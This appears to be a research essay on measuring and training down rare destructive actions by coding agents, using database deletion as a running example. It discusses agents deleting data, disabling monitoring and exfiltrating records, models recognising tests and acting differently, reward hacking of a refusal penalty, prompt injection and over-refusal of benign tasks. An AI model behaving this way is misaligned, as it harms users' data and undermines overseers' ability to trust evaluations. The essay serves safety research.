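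The equation p = h × q already splits p into two levels, and a developer could add more, such as whether the agent finds the password and whether it then writes a command that drops tables. But both sets of experiments concern a single token from a small model that always outputs its most likely token. A deletion by an agent can follow dozens of tool calls and take many forms, and neither paper shows that the estimates are accurate for such deletions.

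### Forecasting from a small test to a large deployment

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) worked with full-size models. They asked how to predict what will happen in a hundred thousand queries from a test of a thousand, which is closer to what a developer needs to know. They gave each query an elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. This probability can be measurable even for a query that has never produced the behaviour, so it is more informative than a count of zero.

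Their forecast concerns the most dangerous queries. They convert each elicitation probability e into a score,

ψ = −log(−log e)

and use a result from the statistics of extremes. For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score is close to a straight line in the upper tail:

log(1/n) = aψ + b

where 1/n is the share of queries that score above ψ. They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to larger n.

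For requests about dangerous chemicals and biological agents, the forecasts used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. They were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude (about a factor of 50), compared with 2.4 for a standard log-normal fit. However, 72% were within a factor of ten, which suggests that a minority of very large errors raised the average. When tests of 900 queries were used to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit. Tests of 1,000 queries were also used to forecast the chance that at least one answer in the whole deployment shows the behaviour, with an average error of about a factor of 20.

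Jones and colleagues also tested for power-seeking, self-preservation and attempts by a model to copy itself elsewhere, but only with multiple-choice questions. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet thousands of different system prompts (a developer's standing instructions) and measured its probability of choosing the misaligned option. In cases where no test prompt pushed that probability above one half, they forecast what share of prompts in deployment would. These forecasts were off by a factor of about 11 on average. They acknowledge that a model's answers to such questions may not match what it does in open-ended tasks.

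In the running example, the developer could stop each of a thousand dangerous tasks at the point of decision and measure the model's probability of writing a specific command that drops the tables, even if that probability is one in a million. This is only a lower bound on q, because the agent could word the command differently or destroy the data in another way. The forecast also assumes that deployment tasks resemble the test tasks and that the straight line continues beyond the data. The rule of three needs only the first assumption, so I would use the forecast to decide what to investigate and the count to support a claim of safety.

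### Rates that developers publish

The largest published measurement of this kind is in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its own employees' use of Codex, its coding agent. For each task, it kept the conversation up to the last turn and had the model being tested produce a new final turn, while a second language model simulated the results of tool calls. A monitor graded the severity of the behaviour from 0 to 4. GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags at severity 3 or above (0.063% of tasks), and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, received 73 (0.135%). Neither received a flag at severity 4.

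By the rule of three, zero cases in 54,218 puts the rate below about 1 in 18,000, so a million tasks could still contain 55 cases. But that bound covers only severity 4, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour that forms part of a broader misaligned plan. The relevant category is severity 3, which includes deleting data from cloud storage without asking the user, disabling monitoring systems, and uploading sensitive data to unapproved services. Astra's rate for all severity 3 behaviour is about 1 in 1,600. The rate for deletions alone is probably lower, since the four flagged cases OpenAI describes all concern access and permissions.

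The difference between the two models is unlikely to be due to chance. If both were equally prone to this behaviour and the flags were independent, a split as uneven as 34 to 73 would occur in well under one comparison in a thousand. The absolute rates are less certain, because they are per turn, whereas p is per rollout, and because a monitor that relies on the model's written reasoning can miss cases. OpenAI reports in the same card that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did. OpenAI also treats the simulation mainly as a signal about risk inside the company, because outside customers' tasks differ.

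The card also reports tests on office and browser tasks with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. Without a written policy on when to ask for confirmation, Sol took destructive actions in 2.9% of these tests and Astra in 0.0%. With the policy, the rate was 0.0% for both. OpenAI made these tests hard on purpose, so the figures are closer to q than to p. A rate of 0.0% is more reassuring when there are more trials, because zero destructive actions in 300 trials would still be consistent with a true rate of 1%.

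Incident reports prove that p is above zero for the actions they describe, but estimating p also requires the number of tasks in which the model could have taken those actions. For example, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which its Claude models ran commands on a server through a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, or worked around restrictions on data. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact.

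### When the agent recognises the test

All these estimates assume that the agent behaves in a test as it would in use. If it recognises a share r of the dangerous tests, then

measured q = r × (q when it recognises the test) + (1 − r) × (q when it does not)

Suppose the agent never deletes anything when it knows it is in a test. If r is 10%, the measured rate is 10% too low, which is small compared with the other errors. If r is 99%, an agent with a true q of 1% appears to have one of 1 in 10,000. Running more tests makes this estimate more precise but doesn't correct it. Averaging r over all tasks can also mislead, because a staged scene with a live password and no backup probably looks more like a test than ordinary work does.

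In the Codex simulation, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of an evaluation in 9.6% of tasks and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model voiced this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer severity 3 flags than Sol, compared with 53% across all tasks. So voiced awareness does not explain the improvement. OpenAI also asked a model to pick the real trajectory from pairs of one real and one simulated trajectory. It picked Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time, where chance would be 50%. These checks cannot rule out that a model recognizes an evaluation without writing that down. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

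Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, found more evaluation awareness. Astra's outputs explicitly showed it in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way, because this awareness was so frequent and testing lasted only three days.

The bias can also make an agent look worse, because an agent that believes the database is fake may delete it carelessly. The UK AI Security Institute ran simulated hacking exercises in which Astra attacked targets outside its assignment. Astra frequently considered in its reasoning whether the environment was simulated, but the institute could not yet say how much this affected its actions.

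An agent that recognizes tests is a particular problem when comparing measurements from before and after training. An agent that trains for 500 steps in one kind of simulator, with a penalty for every deletion, could learn to leave databases alone in general or only in that simulator. Either would lower the measured q. OpenAI saw a slight rise during Astra's training in how often the model reasoned about its grading or monitoring, with differences between datasets. The developer should therefore make both measurements in environments not used in training, preferably on tasks rebuilt from real traffic, and compare how often the agent mentions a test in each.

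## Build training tasks in which the dangerous action is likely

In the running example, a task drawn at random has only about a 1 in 1,300 chance of producing an informative group. Writing tasks for the purpose raises h, and it can also raise q, because the developer can choose the circumstances in which the agent is most likely to delete the data. If the agent deletes the data in 10% of its attempts at a purpose-built task, a group of eight attempts has a 57% chance of being informative, which is about 740 times the chance for a random task.

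### From one failure to a family of tasks

The best starting point is a real failure, either recorded in the logs of real use or found in red-teaming, where testers try to provoke bad behaviour. Suppose the coding agent dropped every table in a live database while repairing a migration. The developer needs the request, the files, the permissions and the full list of commands, because any of them may have contributed.

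Next, the developer looks for the condition that triggers the deletion. They recreate the situation, change one feature at a time and run the agent perhaps 200 times on each version. Suppose it deletes the data 20 times in the original, 19 times when the request is reworded, and twice when the failing test gives a clear error message instead of a vague one. The vague error is then the likely trigger. Two hundred runs per version are enough to distinguish a 10% rate from a 1% rate, but not from an 8% rate.

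The developer then rebuilds that condition in a sandbox, an isolated machine holding a disposable database with plausible records, a working password and no backup. The deletion has to work, because if the sandbox blocks the command, there is no damage to detect and the agent may learn only that such commands fail.

The developer needs more than one version of this scene, and can vary the database software, the programming language, where the agent finds the password, and the reason for wanting a clean start (a failing test or a full disk, for example). Details that should not affect the agent's decision need to vary at random, or the agent may learn to treat one of them as the warning sign.

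The last step is to write a check that detects the harm. It should compare the final state of the database with a copy from before the rollout and look for missing or altered records. Searching the agent's commands for `DROP TABLE` would miss a deletion made through a script, and it would wrongly flag an agent that drops an empty temporary table. Some harms leave the database intact, though. If the agent uploads customer records to an outside server, only a log of network traffic will show it.

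A weak check can make the agent more likely to delete data. Suppose the tests pass in 60% of rollouts that keep the data and 95% of rollouts that delete it. Passing earns one point and a detected deletion loses one. If the check catches a share s of deletions, deleting earns 0.95 − s on average and keeping earns 0.60, so training favours deletion whenever s is below 35%. Even if s is higher, when the check misses every deletion made through scripts, those deletions earn 0.95 on average, and training will move the agent towards them.

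Sha, Tian and colleagues (2025) ran into a version of this problem in *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning*. At first, their reward for refusing malicious requests penalized any output that contained the tag marking a tool call. The model still tried to call tools, but without the tag, so they had to add a classifier to check whether the answer was really a refusal.

### OpenAI's conflicting edits

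OpenAI has published the clearest example of a developer turning an observed failure into a training task. It noticed that its Codex models were more likely to attempt data-destructive actions when they found edits the user had made during the rollout. A command such as `git reset --hard`, which returns files to their last committed version, gives the agent a clean start but also wipes out the user's uncommitted work.

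This dangerous state never arises in a simulator where nobody else edits the files, so OpenAI added a "user model", a simulated user that made conflicting edits while the agent worked. The agent received positive reinforcement if it did not revert those edits by the end of the rollout. OpenAI does not name its training algorithm. Under GRPO, a bonus for keeping the edits has the same effect as an equal penalty for reverting them, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward.

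OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) describes this training and a new evaluation of whether models preserve users' changes and avoid destructive actions. GPT-5-Codex scored 0.66, GPT-5.1-Codex 0.70 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 0.75. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2-Codex, which had the same kind of training, scored 0.76. *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, by thezvi, reports 0.88 for GPT-5.3-Codex.

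It is hard to tell how much of that rise came from the simulated user. The first model that OpenAI describes as having this training gained 5 points over its predecessor, but that predecessor had gained 4 points over the model before it. The largest jump, 12 points, came with GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI describes the same training for that model, plus extra prompting in the Codex command-line program telling the model to clarify conflicting edits with the user before going on. The underlying model also changed. None of these cards includes a comparison of one model trained with and without the simulated user, which would settle the question.

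The scores suggest that the method solves the problem of rarity. If the scores are shares of rollouts, GPT-5-Codex failed in 34% of them, and at that rate 96% of groups of eight would be informative. Even a failure rate of 12% would make 64% of groups informative, compared with 7.7% for a dangerous task in the running example.

OpenAI doesn't report the number of test tasks in its evaluation or a margin of error. It also combines lost edits and other destructive actions into one score, so we can't tell how severe the remaining failures are. OpenAI developed the test to measure this particular intervention, and a high score is weak evidence of how an agent would behave if it found a password and could delete a live database.

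An agent can also avoid destruction without doing its job, since an agent that does nothing preserves every edit. bayesiansapien's *GPT-5.5* (2026), a set of personal notes on a later model, reports that the model's avoidance score rose from 0.86 to 0.90. The score for "perfect reversion", in which the model undoes its own changes without destroying the user's work, rose from 0.18 to 0.52, so the model still managed this harder task only about half the time.

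### Matched harmless tasks

An agent trained only on dangerous database tasks can get full marks by never dropping a table, or by refusing to work on databases at all, which would make it useless for a lot of ordinary work. The remedy is to pair each dangerous task with a harmless one that looks almost the same but in which the same command is correct.

In the running example, the harmless twin has the same failing migration, the same sort of password and the same request. The only difference is that the password is for a scratch database, which, under the project's instructions, developers should drop and recreate when a migration fails. If there are equal numbers of dangerous and harmless versions, an agent that always drops the tables or never drops them gets half of the tasks right. To get them all right, the agent has to find out which database it is connected to.

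The two tasks should differ only in what makes the command harmful, and the agent must be able to discover that difference. If every dangerous task has a file called `production.env` and no harmless one does, the agent can pass by checking for that file name, but this rule will fail when a customer uses a different name.

The evaluation needs harmless tasks as much as dangerous ones. In *RUBAS*, Loye, Su and colleagues (2026) trained the model GLM-4.7-Flash with several different rewards. Two simple ones, a set of rules and a yes-or-no verdict from a separate safety model, lowered its average unsafe-behaviour score from 37.1% to 24.6% and 20.7% respectively. But with both, its accuracy on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a test of ordinary tool use, fell from 68.4% to zero because the model produced repetitive text or failed to call tools. A developer who tested only dangerous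 tasks would have preferred these broken models to the one trained with the paper's more detailed reward, which had an unsafe-behaviour score of 28.2% and could still use its tools.

### Three published training sets

Sha and colleagues had a DeepSeek model write 20,000 user prompts and 5,000 tool outputs. They filtered the results, removed near-duplicates, spot-checked the rest by hand and balanced the classes. Prompts are benign, malicious or sensitive (innocent requests for risky actions). The agent should carry out the benign ones, refuse the malicious ones and ask for confirmation on the sensitive ones. On sensitive prompts, the agent earns the reward only if it asks and then obeys the simulator's answer, which is a random yes or no.

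The random answer is an easy way to give sensitive tasks a safe ending, and an agent can't succeed by asking and then ignoring the answer. But the answer doesn't depend on how dangerous the action is, and the agent learns to ask about anything that resembles a sensitive request. In one of the paper's examples, the agent seeks approval before removing temporary files that a system administrator has just asked it to remove.

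Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, instead took their tasks from Agent-SafetyBench, an existing benchmark with about 2,000 tasks in 349 simulated environments. Some tasks are harmful, some are benign, and some can be done either safely or unsafely. The last kind is most like the database migration, where the request is legitimate and the danger lies in how the agent carries it out.

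Their method, MOSAIC, has the agent plan, optionally write out a safety check, and then act or refuse. It samples four rollouts per task, and a judge model compares every pair and picks the safer and more appropriate one. Each rollout's main reward depends on how many comparisons it wins. The comparisons help when all the rollouts in a group would otherwise get equal rewards. For example, if two rollouts both end in refusal, the judge can pick the one that refused at once over the one that opened a sensitive page first. When Agarwal and colleagues replaced the comparisons with a single score per rollout, refusals of harmful tasks by one model, Qwen2.5-7B, fell from 87% to 79%.

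Loye and colleagues came closest to mass-producing dangerous tasks. They collected 82 environments with 805 tools from public benchmarks and datasets. For each dangerous task, they sampled a risk category, a specific pattern within it and some relevant tools, then had GPT-5.1 write the user's request and the environment. GPT-5.1 also wrote a list of yes-or-no criteria for each task, such as whether the agent called a required tool. Ordinary code checks all the criteria except whether an answer counts as a refusal, which a judge model decides.

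The resulting 2,353 tasks consist of 2,000 harmful, 235 sensitive and 118 benign ones. The benign tasks use neutral tools that the researchers sampled separately, so they are not matched with the dangerous tasks. They can teach the agent to keep working, but not to recognize when a deletion is right.

Each group of researchers used different tests, so the rows below can't be ranked against each other. For unsafe behaviour, lower is better.

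| Training data | Model | Unsafe behaviour, before and after | Ordinary work, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sha and colleagues | Qwen2.5-14B | Falls for malicious tool output: 12.4 to 3.0 | BFCL, live split: 74.8 to 42.2 |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Harm score: 0.18 to 0.09 | Task completion: 0.90 to 0.84 |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Phi-4 | Harm score: 0.06 to 0.09 | Task completion: 0.78 to 0.91 |
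| Loye and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Average of four tests: 52.7% to 15.9% | BFCL: 83.7% to 79.5% |
| Loye and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | Average of four tests: 54.8% to 24.8% | BFCL: 85.3% to 82.5% |

After Sha and colleagues' training, the 14-billion-parameter model lost over 30 points on the live split of BFCL, according to their own table. For that model, it is hard to accept their conclusion that the training does not significantly reduce general performance. The model did improve from 75.0 to 94.6 on a utility test that they built.

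The safety results show the same gap between the researchers' own tests and outside ones. Training raised this model's score from 5.6 to 99.2 on their own malicious prompts, but only from 31.9 to 43.5 on Agent-SafetyBench. They had generated both the training prompts and their test prompts with DeepSeek, so the high score may partly reflect familiarity with how DeepSeek writes malicious requests. A version trained only on dangerous user prompts scored much higher on Agent-SafetyBench, at 88.8, but became far more vulnerable to malicious tool output, where its failure score rose from 12.4 to 51.4. Training on one source of danger evidently doesn't cover the others, and whether an agent can learn to avoid new kinds of danger needs a separate test.

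MOSAIC training made Phi-4 slightly less safe, but that may be a good trade because the model also refused fewer benign tasks. On AgentHarm, which pairs harmful tasks with benign ones that differ only in intent, its refusal rate on the benign tasks fell from 43% to 19%. Qwen3-4B-Thinking's rose from 13% to 23%. The same tasks and reward can correct one model's overcaution and make another model more cautious, so a developer can't rely on someone else's results to choose the right mix of training tasks.

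The most relevant evidence on accidental deletion is a single case from Loye and colleagues, in which a user asks the agent to "clear unnecessary files". Most of the models trained by other methods deleted files despite the risk of permanent loss, while the one trained with RUBAS asked for confirmation. This is encouraging, but one example isn't enough to establish a rate.

### Training a second model to find failures

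People run out of ideas for dangerous tasks, and the agent gets better at the ones they have written. A developer can train a second model, the attacker, to supply new ones. The attacker proposes a task, the agent attempts it, and the attacker is rewarded if the agent does something harmful. The agent trains on the same attempts and is penalized for the harm. This is a practical form of the adversary that Christiano proposed.

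OpenAI's GPT-Red applies the idea to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read, such as a web page or a comment in the code. OpenAI notes in the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max card that a successful injection could make Codex delete all the files on a computer or in a database. Prompt injection suits an automated attacker because the attacker only has to write text, and it is usually easy to check whether the agent followed the hidden instruction.

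That card also shows that a fixed set of attacks can quickly stop being useful. OpenAI wrote training data for prompt injection and a test suite for the Codex environment. The attacks tried to end the agent's task early or make it print "HACKED!" as its answer. GPT-5-Codex had already ignored 98% of them, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max ignored them all. That left no failures to learn from, although a more inventive attacker might still find some.

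A better reward for the attacker than the agent's failure rate is q(1 − q), which is highest when the agent fails in half of its attempts. At that rate, a group of eight attempts is informative 99% of the time. If the reward kept rising with the failure rate, the attacker would look for tasks on which the agent always fails, and those produce no informative groups. With q(1 − q), the attacker has to find harder tasks as the agent improves to keep q near one half, which counteracts the loss of signal that comes with success.

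The attacker may also repeat one trick with small changes, so the developer should reward variety as well. It can also cheat by writing tasks that nobody could do safely. This is less of a worry for prompt injection, where the agent can ignore the hidden text, than for a database task, where the attacker would design the whole environment.

### Checking the tasks before training

Human designers write impossible tasks too. Suppose the only way to make a migration's tests pass is to drop the tables. If passing earns one point and a deletion loses one, a rollout that deletes the data scores 0, and so does one that keeps the data and fails. A group of these rollouts produces no update, however many of them delete the data. With a larger penalty, the agent learns to keep the data, but it may also learn to give up on hard migrations.

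The developer can catch this by writing a safe solution for every task and running it through the grader. The safe solution should score higher than both deleting the data and doing nothing. When the agent should stop and ask, the environment needs a simulated user who can answer, and the grader has to count asking as a success.

The grader also needs to be tested with planted deletions to see which ones it misses. Criteria written by a language model will probably need tightening. In a sample of 200 tasks, Loye and colleagues found that criteria revised by people were generally stricter than the model-written originals.

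The developer then runs a short trial with the current agent to see which tasks are worth keeping. If the agent never deletes anything in 50 attempts at a task, the task probably needs a stronger temptation or a rollout that begins closer to the decision. If it deletes the data every time, the developer should check whether the task lacks a safe route. The deletion rates from this trial are not estimates of q in real use, because the developer chose the tasks to provoke failure.

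The hardest fault to remove is that the tasks look like tests. A folder with three files, a password in plain view and a database called `customer_data_do_not_delete` would make most engineers suspicious, and may make an agent suspicious too. Tasks are less obviously tests when they are rebuilt from real logs, with the clutter of a real project and mostly work unrelated to the danger. The developer can also check them with the real-or-simulated comparison that OpenAI used for its Codex sessions.

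If the agent recognizes the test in all eight rollouts and behaves well, the group contains no deletions and the penalty has no effect. If it recognizes the test in only some, the result may be worse. The rollouts that mention a test keep the data and receive a positive advantage, so training reinforces mentioning a test along with the good behaviour. The developer can detect this by comparing how often the agent mentions a test in rollouts that keep the data and in rollouts that delete it.

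## Start rollouts in dangerous states or force bad steps

Even a well-designed dangerous task may produce few deletions, because the agent can spend dozens of turns on harmless work before it reaches the decision and then usually decides correctly. A developer can get more deletions from the same task by changing where the rollout starts, what the agent has already written or done, or how randomly it picks its next words. If one of these changes raises q in the running example from 1% to 20%, the chance that a dangerous task's group of eight is informative rises from 7.7% to 83%. The number of informative groups then rises from 0.1 to about 1.1 per step, and from about 50 to over 500 for the run.

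### Restoring a saved state

Suppose the agent finds the live password on turn 40 of a 60-turn rollout and has to decide what to do with it on turn 41. The developer can save the machine and the conversation after turn 40 and start eight new rollouts from that point. This takes about 200 turns in total (40 to reach the state and 20 for each continuation), compared with 480 for eight complete rollouts.

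Restoring also makes the training signal less noisy. All eight rollouts start from the same situation, so any difference in their rewards comes from the decision or from something after it. The update covers only what the agent writes from turn 41 onwards, whereas in a complete rollout the penalty for a deletion also falls on the 40 harmless turns before it.

The increase in deletions depends on the task. If one rollout in ten finds the password, and the agent then deletes the data 20% of the time, a group of complete rollouts has a 15% chance of being informative. Starting every rollout with the password already found raises that chance to 83%.

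In the running example, every rollout of a dangerous task enters the dangerous state anyway, so restoring adds deletions only if the developer picks states that are worse than average. One way to find them is to take snapshots from just before past deletions. Let q_s be the deletion rate in state s. States with a higher rate turn up more often in such a collection, so its average deletion rate is

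E[q_s²] / E[q_s]

where E is the average over the dangerous states that the agent normally meets. If the agent deletes the data 20% of the time in 5% of these states and never in the others, q is 1% but the snapshots have an average rate of 20%. If the rate is 1% in every dangerous state, the snapshots also have a rate of 1%, and restoring them only saves turns. The method also needs some past deletions to start from, which an agent with a q of one in a million will not supply.

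Gros, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Through Regret and State Restorations in Evaluation Stages*, tested a more systematic way of choosing states. Their method, RARE, trains small agents in simulated grid worlds and alternates between learning and evaluation. While learning, the agent practises from the ordinary starting points and from an archive of states it has visited before. A state enters the archive if the agent's prediction of future reward jumps sharply there from one step to the next, or if the agent has rarely seen anything like it. During evaluation, the software runs many episodes from each archived state and estimates the agent's regret:

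regret(s) = best result so far from states near s − current result from s

One version of RARE starts episodes more often from states with high regret. The other trains the agent more often on episodes that began in those states. Both versions reserve part of training for the ordinary starting points so that the agent does not forget its original task.

One test used Racetrack, where a car has to reach a goal line without hitting a wall, although its attempts to accelerate sometimes fail. On one map, agents trained with RARE reached the goal with a probability of 0.74, compared with 0.65 for Go-Explore and 0.50 for deep Q-learning. Go-Explore is an earlier method that also returns to saved states but favours the least visited ones, while deep Q-learning always starts from the beginning. On a simpler map, the methods did about equally well. In a second test, where the agent had to open a door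 and avoid moving obstacles, deep Q-learning never found the goal. Go-Explore did find it, and RARE performed better than Go-Explore.

Gros and colleagues also built a map where even the best driver often fails when starting from the bottom cells. When they ranked states only by how poor the results were, without comparing those results to the best seen nearby, training kept returning to the bottom cells although there was little left to improve. A developer who restores the states with the most deletions could likewise keep training on a migration that has no safe solution.

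These results are only loosely relevant to rare catastrophes. The averages leave out agents that never reached the goal, and an agent that still fails in a quarter of its episodes is far from one that fails once in 10,000. RARE's evaluations would also take a lot of compute for a coding agent. During training, they estimate the success rate from each state to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, which by a standard bound can take about 740 episodes per state. For the example agent, that is almost three quarters of the rollouts in a training step. Running 50 continuations from each snapshot would be enough to find and discard the snapshots from which the agent nearly always behaves well.

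### What a restore has to include

The state of a grid world is a handful of numbers, but a coding agent's state includes its files, running programs, databases and the conversation so far. *Belayer* (2026), a system for recovering from crashes during agent training, restores the file system, the running processes and the model's context from the same point in the rollout. Otherwise, the agent might read in its history that it had made a backup when the disk contained none.

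*Belayer* explains that rerunning the earlier commands is not a safe substitute, because many have a different effect the second time. A script that adds a hundred customer records would leave two hundred if it ran twice. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the environment from a checkpoint and takes the agent's earlier outputs and tool results from a log, so nothing has to be rerun.

Services outside the machine are harder to restore. *Planarian* (2026) argues that a system for managing an agent's state has to cover remote services as well as the local machine. *Belayer* avoids the problem by preventing agents from changing external systems. So for training against deletions, the disposable database should run inside the sandbox, where the snapshot will capture it.

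Some systems restore the machine but not the conversation. *Returning to Development States* (2026) describes one that saves full snapshots of a coding agent's sandbox and gives each new attempt a fresh context. The fresh context suits the system's goal of finding a different solution to a hard task. In safety training, though, it could remove the temptation, because the new agent hasn't spent 40 turns failing to fix the migration and doesn't know that it has the password.

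The restore point has to come before any irreversible harm. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026), which trains agents to choose a safe next action from a recorded history, discards histories in which an earlier action has already caused the harm. Under GRPO, a penalty for harm done before the restore point would also cancel out, because all eight rollouts would get it.

Snapshots also go out of date because they record states that an earlier version of the agent reached. After 200 training steps, the agent may no longer look for passwords at all, so the developer should regularly replace old snapshots with ones from recent rollouts.

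### Writing the beginning of a mistake

Even in a dangerous state, an agent may make the wrong choice only rarely. The developer can then write the beginning of the mistake and let the agent continue, which is called prefilling. For example, after the tests fail, the developer could add this sentence to the agent's reasoning: "The schema is beyond repair, so I should drop every table and start again." A prefill can also be an action, such as a command that connects to the live database. The agent might then drop the tables, or stop and check which database it is connected to.

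The update covers only the tokens that the agent chose itself. If the prefill is L tokens long, the update is proportional to

sum over rollouts i of A_i × sum over tokens t > L of ∇ log π(token t | everything before it)

Including the prefill in the loss would make little difference if every rollout in the GRPO group had the same one. The group's advantages add up to zero, so the gradient contributions from the shared tokens would cancel, apart from small effects of clipping and of how the software weights rollouts of different lengths. Training therefore compares only ways of continuing after the bad plan, not the bad plan with a better one.

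To see what this achieves, suppose that every deletion follows a bad plan. Then

q = b × d

where b is the probability that the agent forms the bad plan in a dangerous state, and d is the probability that it deletes the data after forming it. If b is 5% and d is 20%, q is 1%. Prefilling the plan lets the developer train on d directly, at a rate of 20%. If training lowers d to 2%, q falls to 0.1%, a tenfold improvement, even though the agent forms the bad plan as often as before.

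This helps only while the agent can still prevent the damage, so the prefill has to stop at a plan or a reversible action, before the command that drops the tables. To lower b, the developer needs rollouts that start without the prefill, or a way to penalize the forced step itself.

### Prefilled reasoning in practice

The best evidence on prefilling comes from *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, in which Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied models that write out their reasoning before they answer. To test the effect of a bad start, they took the first 200 words of reasoning from the least safe of five related models and made the other four continue from them. On 313 harmful requests, those four models' average share of safe answers fell from 58% to 37%.

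They then trained models from such starts using a method called RECAP, which prefills unsafe reasoning for harmful requests and overcautious reasoning for harmless ones. A model that follows the prefill gets a low reward in both cases. For the coding agent, the prefill would be a plan to drop the tables in the dangerous task and a plan to refuse in the matching harmless task.

The training set had 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless ones that models tend to refuse and 3,000 mathematics problems. Peng and colleagues compared RECAP with ordinary training on the same data. Both used DAPO, a variant of GRPO that discards groups whose rollouts are all good or all bad. The table gives each method's scores, in percent, for a model with 8 billion parameters.

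| Test | Before training | DAPO | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers to harmful requests | 57.8 | 96.8 | 99.7 |
| The same, with unsafe reasoning prefilled | 45.1 | 79.2 | 98.7 |
| Safe answers to disguised harmful requests (WildJailbreak) | 24.4 | 72.9 | 88.8 |
| Helpful answers to harmless requests (XSTest) | 90.4 | 78.0 | 91.9 |
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 90.3 | 93.7 | 93.7 |

Unlike ordinary training, RECAP did not make the model refuse more harmless requests. It also improved the answers to disguised requests, although that test used no prefills. One likely reason is that the model had learned to catch its own bad reasoning. Peng and colleagues found that models trained with RECAP reconsidered their reasoning in 74% of these cases, compared with 44% after ordinary training.

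Recovery is enough in these tests because only the final answer counts, so a bad thought does no harm if the model corrects it before answering. But a coding agent can act partway through its reasoning, and it might run a harmful command before it reconsiders. When Peng and colleagues prefilled unsafe reasoning, 69% of first reconsiderations came after the first quarter of the reasoning that followed, and 12% came in the last quarter.

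When they prefilled every harmful request, the model did not learn to start safe reasoning by itself, and its safety scores were lower than when they prefilled only some of them. The formula q = b × d would predict this, since training on prefilled rollouts alone does nothing to lower b. They settled on prefilling half of the harmful requests. Longer prefills generally helped up to 500 words, but at 700 words both safety and helpfulness declined. Prefilling safe reasoning was worse than no prefilling, apparently because the model could earn the reward by following the reasoning it was given.

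None of this shows that an agent with tools would learn to recover in the same way. The models had 4 to 14 billion parameters and answered requests in text, and the user usually intended the harm in those requests. In the database task, the user's request is innocent and the agent has to notice that its own plan is dangerous.

### How an unsafe past affects the next choice

The effects of prefilling actions instead of reasoning can vary widely between models. In *History Anchors*, Rodríguez Salgado (2026) gave 17 models 100 short scenarios from fields such as finance and healthcare. Each scenario listed three harmful actions already taken and asked the model to choose the next action from two safe and two harmful options.

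With a neutral prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 never chose a harmful action, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did so in 76% of scenarios. When Rodríguez Salgado added one sentence telling the model to stay consistent with the strategy in the history, the rates rose to 98% for Sonnet, 91% for Opus and 96% for GPT-5.5. The sentence had little effect by itself, since no model chose harmful actions more than 8% of the time when the earlier actions were all safe.

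Forcing three bad actions could therefore produce no failures in one model and almost only failures in another, and neither result gives many informative groups. Changing the number of forced actions gives finer control. With the added sentence, Sonnet 4.6 chose a harmful action in 44% of scenarios after one harmful step and in 98% after two. If every scenario had these rates, 99% of groups of eight would be informative after one harmful step but only 15% after two. The true shares are probably lower. Each model answered each scenario once, with randomness turned off, so a rate of 44% could mean that the model always fails in 44% of scenarios and never in the rest.

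The effect was also much weaker in small models from the same families. With the sentence and three harmful steps, GPT-5.4 nano chose a harmful action in only 7% of scenarios, compared with 93% for GPT-5.4. Prefills tuned on a small, cheap model may therefore not work on a large one.

An agent trained in these scenarios, which include an instruction to stay consistent, would learn to disregard an instruction when following it causes harm. That is useful, but accidental deletion is a different problem because the user who asks for a repaired migration has given no such instruction. The percentages also may not carry over to agents that see the results of real tool calls, because the scenarios were multiple-choice questions with invented histories and the models answered without extended reasoning.

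### Raising the sampling temperature

A simpler way to get unusual actions is to make the agent choose more randomly. Sampling software usually has a temperature setting, T, which divides every logit before the softmax. The new probability of an action is

π_T(a) = π(a)^(1/T) / sum of π(b)^(1/T) over all actions b

At a temperature of 1 the probabilities stay the same, and at higher temperatures they move closer together. Suppose the agent has two options and picks the harmful one 1 time in 10,000. Its probability rises to about 0.2% at a temperature of 1.5 and about 1% at 2. The gain is smaller if there are many safe options, because each one starts closer in probability to the harmful option. With 100 equally likely safe options, a temperature of 2 raises the harmful option's probability only to 0.1%.

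Raising the temperature also makes all the other tokens noisier. Suppose the agent has to write a script of 200 tokens, and at each token it has a 99.9% chance of choosing the right one and only one wrong alternative. It writes the whole script correctly 82% of the time at a temperature of 1, 14% of the time at 1.5 and 0.2% of the time at 2. Many of the extra failures would be garbled commands, and some of the extra deletions would be kinds of slips that the agent never makes at its normal temperature.

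In the running example, raising q from 1% to 20% in a single two-way choice would take a temperature of about 3.3. At that temperature, the agent would get about one in nine of the script's tokens wrong. Combining a higher temperature with a restored state is more practical, because the developer can raise the temperature only for the turn when the agent decides. The samples still come from a different distribution than the one the agent uses after release, but importance weights can correct for this.

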